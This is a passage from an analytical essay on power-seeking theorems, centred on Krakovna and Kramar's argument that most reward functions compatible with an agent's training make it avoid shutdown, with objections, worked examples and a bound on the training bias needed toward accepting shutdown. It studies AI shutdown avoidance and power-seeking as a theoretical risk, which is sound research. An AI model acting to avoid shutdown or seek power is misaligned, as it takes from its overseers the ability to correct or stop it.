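These results need adjusting when there are infinitely many worlds. If the prizes never end and their values are independent draws from a normal distribution, waiting is better every day, so the agent never takes a prize, as in the stopping chain. The bias against chance also depends on how one divides the outcomes into cells. Suppose one act leaves the 2-kilogram vehicle's speed between 1 and 4 metres per second, and another leaves it between 6 and 9. With cells of equal width in speed, both acts leave the same amount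 to chance. With cells of equal width in energy, the first act leaves less to chance, because it covers 15 joules and the second covers 45.

Independence is also a poor fit for continuous spaces. In a reply to comments on a draft, Gallow asked critics which distribution they would use instead. A Gaussian process is one answer, but it requires choosing a correlation length.

### Goals compatible with training

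Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to connect the theorems to training. They start from two gaps in the earlier results, which don't account for how training shapes the goals agents learn, or for the fact that an agent may not learn to pursue the reward that trained it. Turner stressed the second point in a 2022 post, *Reward is not the optimization target*. A distribution over the rewards designers might write is therefore not a distribution over the goals agents end up with.

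Krakovna and Kramar assume that the trained agent learns some goal, which they represent as a reward function. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In CoinRun, it includes functions that reward reaching the coin and functions that reward reaching the end of the level.

They then place the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. No state from training is reachable from there, and the shutdown state is also new. Rewards are never negative, and the agent collects the shutdown reward only once. The proof has three steps:

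1. Take a compatible reward function that makes shutdown optimal, and swap the reward of shutdown with that of a new state to which the agent can keep returning.
2. If the agent is patient enough to collect more than one discounted visit's worth of reward in that state, shutting down is no longer optimal.
3. The swap changes only rewards that the agent never met in training, so the new function is still compatible.

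If n states can play this role, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals make the agent avoid shutdown.

The third step may fail if optimal behaviour in training takes later rewards into account, because moving a large reward to a new state could then make the training behaviour suboptimal. This can't happen if the agent had no way to reach that state during training, which is true of separate game levels but not of a robot that could have left its training room.

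Krakovna and Kramar assume finitely many states and a uniform draw from the compatible set. Even with finitely many states, the compatible set has no uniform distribution unless one caps the rewards. Multiplying all rewards by 10 doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so the set is unbounded. With infinitely many states, a cap is not enough, but the swaps still work for any distribution over the compatible set that swapping leaves unchanged. For example, suppose the new state opens onto an endless corridor with a one-state loop at every step. At a discount rate of 0.9, the nearest 22 loops meet the condition, so shutdown is optimal with probability at most 1/23, or about 4%. At 0.99, the nearest 459 loops meet it, and the upper bound is about 0.2%.

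These figures depend on the agent collecting the shutdown reward only once. If it collected that reward at every step, as in the eight-state environment, the swap would be guaranteed to work only for a loop one step away.

The result also assumes that training does not constrain rewards in new states. Thorstad would object to this assumption, and continuous models often violate it. If rewards vary smoothly, training gives some information about rewards in nearby new states, and if rewards are weighted sums of features, training in some states constrains rewards in all of them.

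The drone's reward has three features, for being off, over the lake and over the forest, and their weights can be ordered in six ways. If the drone hovered over the lake in training when it could have hovered over the forest, three orders remain. Being off ranks first in one of them, the same odds as before. If it also switched off when its only alternative was the forest, two orders remain, and being off ranks first in one. Every goal compatible with this behavior then makes the drone switch off at a new site with nothing but forest, even though it could hover over infinitely many points there.

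### How strong a bias training needs

The swap argument can allow for training that favours some goals over others. Let q be the probability that training produces a goal under which shutdown is strictly best. Suppose n different swaps each turn all such goals into goals that favour staying on, and no two swaps ever produce the same goal. Suppose also that each swap makes these goals at most c times less probable. The swapped goals then have a total probability of at least nq/c, and since probabilities can't add up to more than 1,

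q ≤ c/(c + n).

With 1,000 swaps, q is at most 9% when the bias towards accepting shutdown is c = 100, and can be as high as 91% when c = 10,000.

If there are infinitely many swaps and c has a fixed limit, q must be 0, because a bounded training bias towards shutdown, however strong, can't outweigh infinitely many alternatives. For q to be positive, the bias has to grow along the list. If it doubles with each further alternative, for example, q can be as high as 1/2.

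Thorstad's example shows how this can happen. A decent upbringing turns a person against crime in general, so if the total probability of criminal values is 1%, a longer list of crimes only divides that 1% more finely. The bias against each crime therefore grows with the list. Training could have the same effect if it taught an agent a general attitude to staying on against instructions, but not if the agent learned separate values for each thing it could do while running. Which of these happens depends on how learned goals generalise, and we can't determine that by adding states to the model.

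The distribution over reward functions matters least when one option lets an agent bring about nearly anything it wants. Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is more likely to predict the behaviour of agents that have opportunities to gain absolute or near-absolute power. Such opportunities are rarer in an infinite environment, because the further away a state is, the less of its discounted time an agent can spend there.
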